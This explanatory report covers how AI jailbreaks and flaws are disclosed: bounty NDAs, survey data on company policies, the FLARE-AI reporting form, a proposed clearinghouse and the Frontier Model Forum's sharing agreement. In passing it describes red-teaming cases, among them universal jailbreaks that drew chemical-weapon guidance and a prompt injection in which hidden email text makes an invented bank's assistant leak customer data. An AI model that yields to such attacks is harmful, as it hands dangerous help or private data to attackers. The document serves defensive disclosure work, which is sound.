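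### What participants must keep secret

Under OpenAI's April terms, all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Completions are the model's answers. Anthropic's equivalent rule bars participants from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without Anthropic's express consent. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, and Gleave quote the rule in their August 2026 article on jailbreak disclosure.

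These terms cover much more than the attack. A participant can't publish a success rate or say how long a fix took, although neither would help an attacker much. A participant who thinks the company wrongly rejected a working jailbreak can't show anyone the correspondence. OpenAI's April prize went only to the first universal jailbreak. If five participants had found the same one, only one could have claimed the main prize, but all five would have had to stay silent, and other developers would not have learned how easy the jailbreak was to find.

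Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with coordinated disclosure, where silence is temporary and finders can warn other affected companies. They call it legally ambiguous whether a bounty participant may report a jailbreak to a second developer, but the quoted wording looks closer to a ban. Someone who jailbreaks GPT-5.6 and suspects the prompt also works on Claude would have to reveal a finding to warn Anthropic. The participant could ask OpenAI for permission or ask it to pass on the warning, but OpenAI has little to gain from helping a rival.

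In the rules for its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws in other organizations' services. Adding that promise to the biology program would settle most of the uncertainty on Anthropic's side.

The developers' best argument for NDAs is the danger of early publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a jailbreak published before a fix could lead to serious harm, and they cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. This danger justifies keeping the prompt secret until a fix is in place. It also justifies permanently withholding any weapon instructions the model produced, since those stay dangerous after the jailbreak stops working.

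Even a fixed jailbreak can be dangerous to publish, which is some reason to keep it secret. A prompt that no longer works on Claude may still work on other companies' models, and a slightly different version may get past Claude's new filter. But if the prompt still works elsewhere, the other companies need to hear about it. The danger of publication is therefore a good reason to forbid publishing the prompt, but not to forbid warning those companies privately.

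Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public, which is harder to judge. Some of the secrecy has an ordinary explanation, since Anthropic's 2025 bounty gave participants access to unreleased safeguards. Figures on how often the companies refuse disclosure requests would be good evidence, but the article has none. It quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's program but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Comments like this show that the terms put some people off, but they don't show how many capable testers the programs have lost.

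### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks and points researchers to the company's private programs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that researchers who don't get into a bounty, or won't sign an NDA, have no safe way to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons directly to a developer.

Outsiders have several ways to report jailbreaks, but they usually lack one that combines legal protection, a promised reply and a way to reach everyone affected. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty but gives an email address for reporting them. Since May 2025 it has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people come across on social media and other public platforms. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of jailbreaks across several developers. A finder can also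 sell to an intermediary such as 0DIN, whose *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's safeguards, a small fraction of what the developers pay.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, asks researchers to email jailbreaks to its safety team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the team a universal jailbreak with screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response.

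This is one case, told by the person who sent the report, and SpaceXAI may have fixed the flaw without replying. But someone who reports a flaw and gets no reply can't tell whether it is still open, or whether to report it to a government or another developer instead.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies might ignore such reports for fear that a written record of a risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. They don't show that this happened at SpaceXAI. Ignoring a report would also be risky, since the sender keeps a copy of the email and could produce it in court.

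### Google's objection to paying for jailbreaks

Google runs a bounty for flaws in its AI products but deliberately excludes jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it pays the top reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data. Google doesn't pay for prompt injection itself, but an attack like the one on the invented bank could earn a reward in a Google product for the leak it causes. Google asks users to report harmful content through the product itself.

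Google's reason is that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They disagree, and say that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

Good evidence supports them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also built its classifier against the Amazon technique within weeks. But Google is right that such fixes are incomplete. If an attacker tried 20 different prompts, and each independently had a 4.4% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a patient attacker can still succeed when the average rate is low. A bounty helps here by showing the developer which attacks still get through, though it can't show that none remain.

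Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is reasonable when the chatbot produces insults on request, but not when it provides help with weapons, because the people at risk are not using the chatbot.

A more practical objection is the amount of work needed to sort submissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes a joint post in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute broadly welcomed the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties but warned that triage could be expensive. They also advised companies to deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* limit this work by excluding harmful uses that other tools already allow. Similarly, Anthropic's severity scale gives such jailbreaks its lowest level.

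In-product reporting can capture the model and the conversation automatically, an advantage that Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't mention. But when they tried Google's version, they found no acknowledgment, no way to follow a report and no place to describe a method. A thumbs-down on one answer works for a user who happens to see something harmful, but not for a researcher with a technique that produces hundreds of harmful answers.

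### What 264 AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, is the most thorough survey of these policies. The team took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products, then searched each company's website, bounty platforms and search engines for a way to report flaws. They found 168 policies, some little more than an email address. They found no reporting channel for the other 96 companies (36%).

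Forty percent of the companies ran bounties, but only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The team then read those 48 policies to see what the companies accepted.

| Type of flaw | Companies accepting it | Companies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
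| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Companies tend to accept flaws described as familiar security failures and exclude those described by what the model said. They most often justified exclusions by saying the flaw had no demonstrated security impact or the model was behaving as expected. Others said nobody could reproduce the flaw reliably, or that they couldn't patch it.

The counts for each flaw are small, so the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking is more reliable than any exact percentage. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The makers of the coding tool Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection even though their policy didn't mention AI. The team had no access to private bounties, and its data end in August 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their programs.

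Piao and colleagues also recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use. Otherwise, an outside researcher who jailbroke the invented bank's assistant might not know that the model's developer needed to be told.

### Usage policies and safe harbor

A researcher testing whether a model will help make a nerve agent has to ask it for that help. Developers' usage policies forbid such requests, and their monitoring systems can't easily distinguish testers from attackers. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Computer-crime laws are also a risk because they punish unauthorized access, and a company might argue that breaking its terms made the researcher's access unauthorized.

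A safe harbor clause is a company's promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws but in only 18% of the others, which comes to roughly 54 companies, about a fifth of the sample. They counted any policy with such a clause, whether or not it covered jailbreaks.

In its security bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows them. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, and it doesn't mention account bans. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. It also excludes jailbreaks from the bounty but invites researchers to report them by email, so a researcher who did so would have a good argument for protection but no certainty.

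A clause covering jailbreaks should mention them explicitly and protect the tester's account. It could still require testers to stop once they have demonstrated the flaw and to delete any weapon instructions. An independent researcher who wanted to attack the hypothetical bank's assistant would need both the bank and the developer to agree to such a clause, because either could object.

### Narrower agreements and public grading

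Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but limit them to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period, and could notify governments and other affected developers before that. This division is sensible because it keeps secret the parts an attacker could use directly, while the general technique and the success rate eventually become public. Some techniques, such as "fix this code", are so simple that even a general description reveals the attack, so someone would still have to check each description before release.

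They also want each developer to publish its grading rubric in enough detail for an expert to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies as severe. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. But a precise rubric for weapons might reveal which missing details matter most to someone building a weapon. Developers could publish the general criteria and show the precise ones only to vetted experts.

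OpenAI has already met another request, for year-round programs, but only for biology. The two authors also want permanent channels for other serious harms and regular exchange of jailbreak data between developers.

### An independent clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over most of this work. A researcher would prove their identity and submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would grade it against a common standard, with outside specialists checking any dangerous output. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would pay and credit the researcher. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

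Participating developers would fund the rewards. Rival companies have already shared this kind of cost, for instance by sponsoring the Gray Swan contest that Kahn reported. But paying for every jailbreak could be expensive. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. At OpenAI's rate, 100 of them would cost $5 million, and many would probably be variations on the same method. The clearinghouse could pay once for several flaws with the same cause, as Anthropic's security bounty does.

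Equal contributions would also be unfair to companies with strong safeguards, because the clearinghouse would spend more of its time on everyone else's models. Charging by the number of valid reports would fix that but would give companies a reason to dispute reports. A fee based on revenue would avoid both problems. SpaceXAI and others could still decline to join, which would leave their users with the least protection.

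Trust may be harder to get than money. Researchers might suspect that an organization dependent on developers' money would grade leniently. It would help if developers committed funding for several years and couldn't withdraw it over a bad grade. Developers might worry about the simultaneous notice to governments, especially after officials responded to the Fable 5 report with an export order. Some jailbreakers publish under pseudonyms and wouldn't want to identify themselves. FAR.AI's work for developers and governments gives Gleave firsthand knowledge of the problem but also a professional interest in how any new system works.

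A breach could do great damage, since the clearinghouse would hold working attacks on many companies' models. Even large AI companies have had trouble keeping intruders out. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026 that researchers from a small Indian firm, Hacktron, had broken into OpenAI.

The number of jailbreaks at risk depends on how fast developers fix them. If the clearinghouse receives ten valid jailbreaks a month and deletes each one after it is fixed, it holds about 20 working jailbreaks at any time when fixes take two months, and about 120 when they take a year. For open-weight models, the number would keep growing, since fixes don't reach copies already downloaded.

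Deletion conflicts with another part of the proposal, in which the clearinghouse would host shared collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers. Those collections would be valuable to thieves even if none of the attacks still worked on the original model, because some would probably work on others. The clearinghouse could instead encrypt each prompt, send it to the affected developers, and keep only the scores, the dates and a hash. Developers would then have to build their own training collections, duplicating some work, but a thief who broke into the clearinghouse would find only the attacks that hadn't yet been graded or whose flaws hadn't yet been fixed.

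## FLARE-AI, a common form for reporting AI flaws

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would let a finder submit a jailbreak once and reach every affected developer. Another group of researchers made a similar proposal in 2025 and has since built part of it, a website called FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI). The finder fills out one form, and the site turns the answers into a report that the finder can send to many organizations. This could save finders a lot of repeated work, but it gives them no control over what recipients do with the report.

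### The 2025 proposal and a trial at DEF CON

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes a 2025 proposal by 34 authors. People who find flaws would fill in a standard report with the system's name, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. If the flaw appears in a model's answers, the report should also include how often it appears. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone affected, from suppliers of training data to makers of apps. For sensitive flaws, the center would decide how long to wait before telling the public and would handle requests for more time.

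Some of the same people had already tested flaw reports at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The participants filed 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024).

To win, a participant had to show that OLMo didn't match its published documentation. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they contained one example of a known kind of failure and no evidence of a wider pattern. The organizers then added $50 prizes for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. By the end of the first day, reviewers had received so many jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them. But the small prizes kept some people going. One security engineer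 started with single prompts, talked repeatedly with the reviewers, learned to demonstrate general failures and won $2,350.

The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so a participant couldn't report five successful attacks and hide ninety-five failed ones. An ordinary web form has no such record, so whoever receives the report has to trust the finder's success rate or repeat the test.

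Even with those records, the cause of a failure could be hard to identify. While handling reports, the reviewers discovered that OLMo's safety filter had a looser setting than they had expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer. Participants couldn't have known this, so they couldn't have said which part of the system was at fault.

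### Twelve existing systems

To design their own form, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve others from AI developers, security agencies and public databases. They did this between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic opened its program for jailbreaks of Fable 5. Three of the twelve accept anonymous reports, nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organizations. The shortest form, OpenAI's on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, while MITRE's has 53.

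The count of eight probably overstates how common coordination is, because a company can have a coordination policy and still never warn a competitor. The eight include forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the team found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors.

Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or soon will. Organizations that receive reports told the team that they need this information to decide which reports to handle first. It also affects whether an embargo is useful, because an embargo protects nobody if the jailbreak is already on social media.

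Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, CERT/CC and the bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Other comments changed the questions. For instance, the form now has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society, because flattery from a chatbot may do little harm to one user but a great deal across millions.

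### One report from start to finish

Suppose the invented bank allows its tester to report the email attack through FLARE-AI. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tester answers no, yes and no. FLARE-AI classifies the report as a vulnerability and shows only the questions that apply to vulnerabilities. With other answers, it could have classified the report as an incident, a security incident or a hazard, which is a condition that may lead to harm.

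Longpre and colleagues list six compulsory fields: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The identifier doesn't have to be a name, since contact details are optional. The reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the attack, supporting files and plans for publication.

The success rate is also optional, so the tester could leave out the 14 successes in 50 attempts. It would be better to require a rate for attacks on models and accept "unknown" as an answer.

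FLARE-AI next produces a file that other organizations' software can read. Its developers designed the file to convert into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and several databases use, so recipients don't have to retype anything. The tester can download the file without sharing it, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and databases. The site preselects some of them based on the tester's answers.

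FLARE-AI can't yet deliver reports to most organizations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the site at its July 1 launch as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. For the others, the finder gets a list of recipients and has to send the file themselves. A finder who doesn't realize this could think a developer has received a warning when it hasn't.

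### Why the site keeps no copy

By default, FLARE-AI creates the report without storing it on a server, so the finder decides whether anyone else sees it. Longpre and colleagues worried that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, a risk the clearinghouse proposal shares.

The drawback is that the site can't recognize when several reports describe the same jailbreak. Security researchers warned the team about floods of reports with only slightly different prompts, and suggested using software to detect similar ones. Such software needs earlier reports for comparison, so each recipient would have to run it on its own collection. Those collections are also targets for theft. FLARE-AI avoids adding another target, but an attacker could still obtain a report sent to ten organizations by breaching the least secure one.

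Reports of child sexual abuse material need different treatment because possessing the material can be a crime, even as evidence of a flaw. A finder who attached an image to a report might break the law, and so might anyone who received it. Of the twelve systems, only the AI Incident Database's form had guidance on this, although Google directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

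If the finder answers yes to the third opening question, FLARE-AI blocks the report and explains which authorities to contact. The guidance also appears if the finder later selects a related category, such as harm to children. Child safety experts had suggested sending the evidence to the authorities and letting FLARE-AI accept a stripped-down report that identified the model. Blocking these reports entirely avoids spreading illegal material, but it also removes a quick way to tell the developer that its model can produce such material.

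### More recipients and more chances of a leak

Zhu and colleagues say someone who finds a flaw might want to warn a dozen organizations, which could take a day or more with existing forms. FLARE-AI removes most of that work, and with it a practical limit on how widely people share attacks.

Sending every recipient the same report is a poor default for an unfixed jailbreak, because any of them might leak the exact prompts. As a made-up example, suppose a finder selects four developers that can fix the flaw and six other organizations, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking what it receives. If all ten receive the exact prompts, the chance that at least one leaks them is about 18%. If only the four developers receive the prompts and the other six get a general description, the chance falls to about 8%.

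FLARE-AI's design includes access controls that would give developers the full technical details but give incident databases only public information. Until those controls and the routing are fully working, a finder can download the report and prepare the two versions by hand. One of the two file formats includes a second copy of all the original answers, so a tester who deleted the bank's name from the main fields would have to delete it from that copy too.

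Optional details such as location, industry and session ID help a developer find the problem in its logs, but together they could identify the bank even without its name. The design also includes an automatic scan for personal information, which should catch a customer's email address but could easily miss a phrase like "the country's second-largest mortgage lender".

A report can request an embargo, but the recipient sees the details of the flaw before agreeing to anything, and the form doesn't bind it to the embargo. The recipient may also expect a different disclosure date. In the sample report that Longpre and colleagues publish, the finder plans to disclose the flaw within 30 days, while CERT/CC typically waits 45. If the finder is anonymous and left no contact details, nobody can ask them for more time.

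A finder reporting a dangerous flaw would often do better to select only CERT/CC, whose case-handling platform is one of FLARE-AI's destinations. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC staff will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The finder still fills in only one form, and someone with experience decides who else needs the prompts. Testers who have signed an NDA need permission even to report to CERT/CC.

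### Public and restricted databases

Leaks matter less if the finder has also sent the report to a database that publishes it. Possible destinations for a FLARE-AI report include two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), as well as MITRE, which runs a restricted exchange for AI incidents.

| | AI Incident Database | AVID | MITRE's incident sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
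| What it covers | Harm or near harm with a public source; "issues" that have not yet caused harm | Failures of general-purpose AI | Incidents in AI systems in real use |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone | Trusted contributors |
| What readers get | A summary, the sources, and the names of the developer and deployer | Reports with varying amounts of measurement | Anonymized technical data |
| The bank's test result | An "issue" at most, and only with a public source | Could appear as a report | Probably out of scope |

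The AI Incident Database records events already documented in public, such as in a news article. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to record who built the system, who used it and who suffered harm. If criminals stole customers' balances through the bank's assistant and a newspaper reported it, the entry would name the bank as the deployer. The database is therefore the wrong place for a confidential test.

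A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice would qualify, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually wouldn't. Most red-team findings would be issues under these rules, because a test reveals what could go wrong before anyone is harmed.

AVID, run by the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is closer to a list of test results. It divides its reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain. It also has a category for vulnerabilities, but its current release adds none because people still disagree about what an AI vulnerability is. The alliance plans to add to the database every one to two weeks. Frequent publication helps defenders who want examples to test against, but a finder should wait until a flaw has a fix before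 submitting the exact prompts.

MITRE launched its incident exchange in 2024 as part of ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI systems. Anyone can submit an incident. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the data only with trusted contributors. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) compares the exchange to the CVE list and to ASIAS, a program for sharing aviation safety data. The aviation comparison fits better because airlines pool sensitive safety records in ASIAS, while CVE records are public.

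MITRE's exchange protects clients much better than the public databases do, but it covers real-world incidents, so it seems to exclude a finding from a test that harmed nobody. The bank's tester therefore has two public databases to report to and no obvious restricted one.

### Use so far and the cost of reading reports

The trials with security researchers helped the team fix confusing terms and add missing options. The trials didn't measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, or whether developers learn of flaws sooner and repair them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. As of early December 2026, no figures on the site's use seem to be public.

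A fair test could give some finders FLARE-AI and others a list of the existing forms, then compare how many affected developers learned of each flaw and how long the repairs took. Recipients of the reports would have to supply most of this data, since the site stores nothing by default. The number of submissions alone would be a poor measure, because many could be worthless.

Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, reports a similar concern from Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company. Chowdhury thought FLARE-AI could be useful but warned that minor issues can flood reporting schemes. The DEF CON reviewers had this problem with 200 reports, and sending each report to many organizations would multiply it. If rejecting a bad report takes half an hour, sending it to twelve organizations wastes six hours. Having a coordinator check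 reports first would avoid most of this waste, but coordinators also have limited staff.

Chowdhury also said that such schemes need credible organizations behind them. CERT/CC, MITRE and several developers have helped with FLARE-AI, but the developers consulted haven't necessarily promised to act on reports. A company can still ignore a report, as SpaceXAI appeared to ignore Barton-Cooper's email. Small developers may want to cooperate but lack the staff to connect their systems.

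Congress may add some official backing. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on a House bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* reports that the bill has passed in committee. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. The amendment's definition of a flaw is nearly the same as FLARE-AI's and explicitly includes flaws that involve no malice and have caused no harm, so red-team findings would qualify. Reporting would be voluntary, and developers would not have to respond. NIST would work out with industry and researchers when a flaw should become public.

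## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

A finder who sends a report through FLARE-AI has no say over what the recipients do with it. In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a stricter agreement among themselves that limits who receives information about a flaw and what they may use it for.

The six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023. Member fees fund it, and member representatives sit on its board, according to its *Our mission* page.

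### What the agreement covers

The agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members can exchange:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as details of who is attacking the models and how
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons

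Most red-team findings about a model would fit the first category, but the Forum describes the agreement as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons clearly falls within that scope. The leak at the invented bank probably doesn't, but if the bank's developer discovered that the same hidden text could steer many companies' models, that weakness might qualify.

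### Limits on how members use a finding

A promise of secrecy stops a recipient from passing information on, but the recipient can still use it internally for any purpose. Suppose Anthropic gave Google 5,000 jailbreak prompts and Claude's answers to them, and Google promised only to keep them secret. Google could train Gemini on Claude's answers to make it a better product. Its sales staff might also tell customers that Claude was easy to break, without revealing any of the prompts.

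The Frontier Model Forum's agreement rules out such uses. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Permitted use | Example with a shared collection of jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Recognize an attacker who has used the same prompts elsewhere |
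| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train a model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan for the day a jailbreak spreads online |
| Model evaluations | Try the prompts on a new model before release |
| Safeguards | Train a filter to block the technique |
| Safety research | Study why the technique works on several models |
| Safety guidance | Revise the company's internal safety rules |
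| Monitoring and detection | Search usage logs for earlier attempts |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check the company's own products for the same flaw |

These limits should make companies more willing to share, but safety is hard to separate from commercial advantage. A filter trained on a competitor's jailbreaks may also block fewer harmless requests, which makes the product more attractive. Violations would also be hard to detect. Anthropic could trace a leaked prompt to the recipient who leaked it by giving each one a slightly different collection, but it would have much more trouble proving that a competitor had trained a product on the data.

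The limits apply to recipients, so they don't restrict what a company does with its own discoveries. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the agreement before Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the US government in June 2026. The nine uses don't explicitly include warning customers. A bank that pays to use a member's model would benefit from a better filter but might never hear about the jailbreak that prompted it.

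### Why competitors need antitrust advice

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge many others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most safety cooperation would probably pass this test.

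A finding can still contain commercial information. For example, a jailbreak tested on an unreleased model may reveal that the model exists and roughly what it can do. Felstead warns that details such as planned release dates and prices could help competitors coordinate even without a formal agreement.

What the companies do after sharing may matter more. If Google tells OpenAI about a jailbreak and each company decides separately to delay a launch, they haven't agreed to restrict anything. If they agree to delay their launches until both have a fix, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit supply, which is usually illegal regardless of motive.

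Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies even from lawful sharing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that company lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and official advice on a particular plan often takes months. The article relies partly on private remarks by company employees, and its authors helped develop the legislation they recommend. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

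The Forum's experience supports them to some extent. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Preventing distillation protects both their business and public safety, so the two are again hard to separate.

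Before the agreement, the Forum spent about a year working with members' lawyers and technical experts to define what they could share. It says it built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Because members have already agreed on the scope, they should need less legal advice each time a researcher finds a jailbreak. But Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, and the Forum doesn't explain in its 2026 publications who checks a submission for commercial information.

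### Legal protection for sharing AI findings

Companies that exchange ordinary cyber threat information have had clearer antitrust protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts such exchanges from antitrust law when their purpose is to protect computer systems or the information on them. Sharing the bank's email attack might qualify because the attack threatens stored customer data. Sharing a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions probably wouldn't qualify, because the jailbreak threatens no computer system. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Congress extended the law in February 2026 only until the end of September, so the law was a poor basis for long-term plans.

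A bill introduced in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect the sharing of information about six kinds of AI security risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons and certain serious risks to critical infrastructure. The bill would cover the weapons jailbreak but probably not the leak of a few customers' balances. Just Security says companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. They would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information they received, much like the Forum's limits.

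The bill would protect small developers as well as the Forum's members. Google supports it and said in a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) that it would give the industry "clear rules of the road". By late August the House version had gone to the Judiciary Committee but hadn't received a vote, according to FastDemocracy's page on the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

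### What the members have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests on subjects such as biology or hacking that could have harmless or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum called the first year's results promising and said sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

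Neither publication reports how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly recipients responded or whether anyone outside the Forum reviewed the results. Outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute regularly or one or two supply nearly everything. The repositories are still significant because they show that competitors will exchange attack material and not just general warnings. A count of the shared jailbreaks that also worked on a recipient's model would be useful. If many did, members would have a strong reason to keep sending them.

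### Who is inside the group

A small group can exchange more dangerous material than a large one because fewer recipients could leak it. The Forum's members develop or deploy advanced models at scale, so they can act on what they learn. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can notice when a member takes findings but never contributes any.

Members could also use the agreement to share findings that other arrangements don't pass on. Anthropic could send the other members the Gray Swan attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, which the competition's organizers hadn't sent them. OpenAI could share a jailbreak from its biology bounty, even though the finder has signed an NDA. The Forum hasn't said whether members forward findings from these sources.

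The most serious objection is that the group leaves out many developers whose models attackers can use. As of late July, according to Just Security, its members included neither SpaceXAI nor any startup. According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum requires a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and has processes for reviewing their safety, and to support the Forum financially for at least three years. These conditions are reasonable for a trusted group, but they exclude companies with weak safety practices, whose users may most need the warnings.

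Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak, comes from a Forum member.

Companies that build products on these models, and researchers who test them, have no direct access to the exchange. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member can't be sure the other members will hear of it. Gleave notes that developers don't guarantee that they will act on findings, even those from established testers.

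Outsiders also have to trust the members to follow the limits on use, because the Forum's public descriptions of the agreement mention no audits or penalties. An independent auditor could examine a sample of exchanges and report whether members followed the rules, without publishing any prompts. The Forum could also send companies outside the group a description of each technique and its severity, without the prompts.

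### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after an event that meets defined criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected company's own staff.

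A single jailbreak could involve all three. If OpenAI's testers found one that got a model to help with a biological weapon, OpenAI could share it with other members before anyone misused it. If an attacker later used it to cause serious harm, OpenAI might have to report the incident to a government agency. OpenAI's response would include blocking the attacker's account and strengthening the filter, and the agency could be unable to help with either even if it received the report promptly.

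The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. Its brief offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible. If a law required developers to report every serious vulnerability they knew about, a company that accepted 5,000 jailbreaks from a competitor might have to test them all quickly and report each one that worked on its own model. Its lawyers might therefore advise against accepting them.

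The Forum's members also have an interest in this argument, because they would have to report. The brief recommends defining reportable incidents narrowly and says that near misses and less serious events generally suit voluntary channels better. This would leave many embarrassing findings in a system that the members control.

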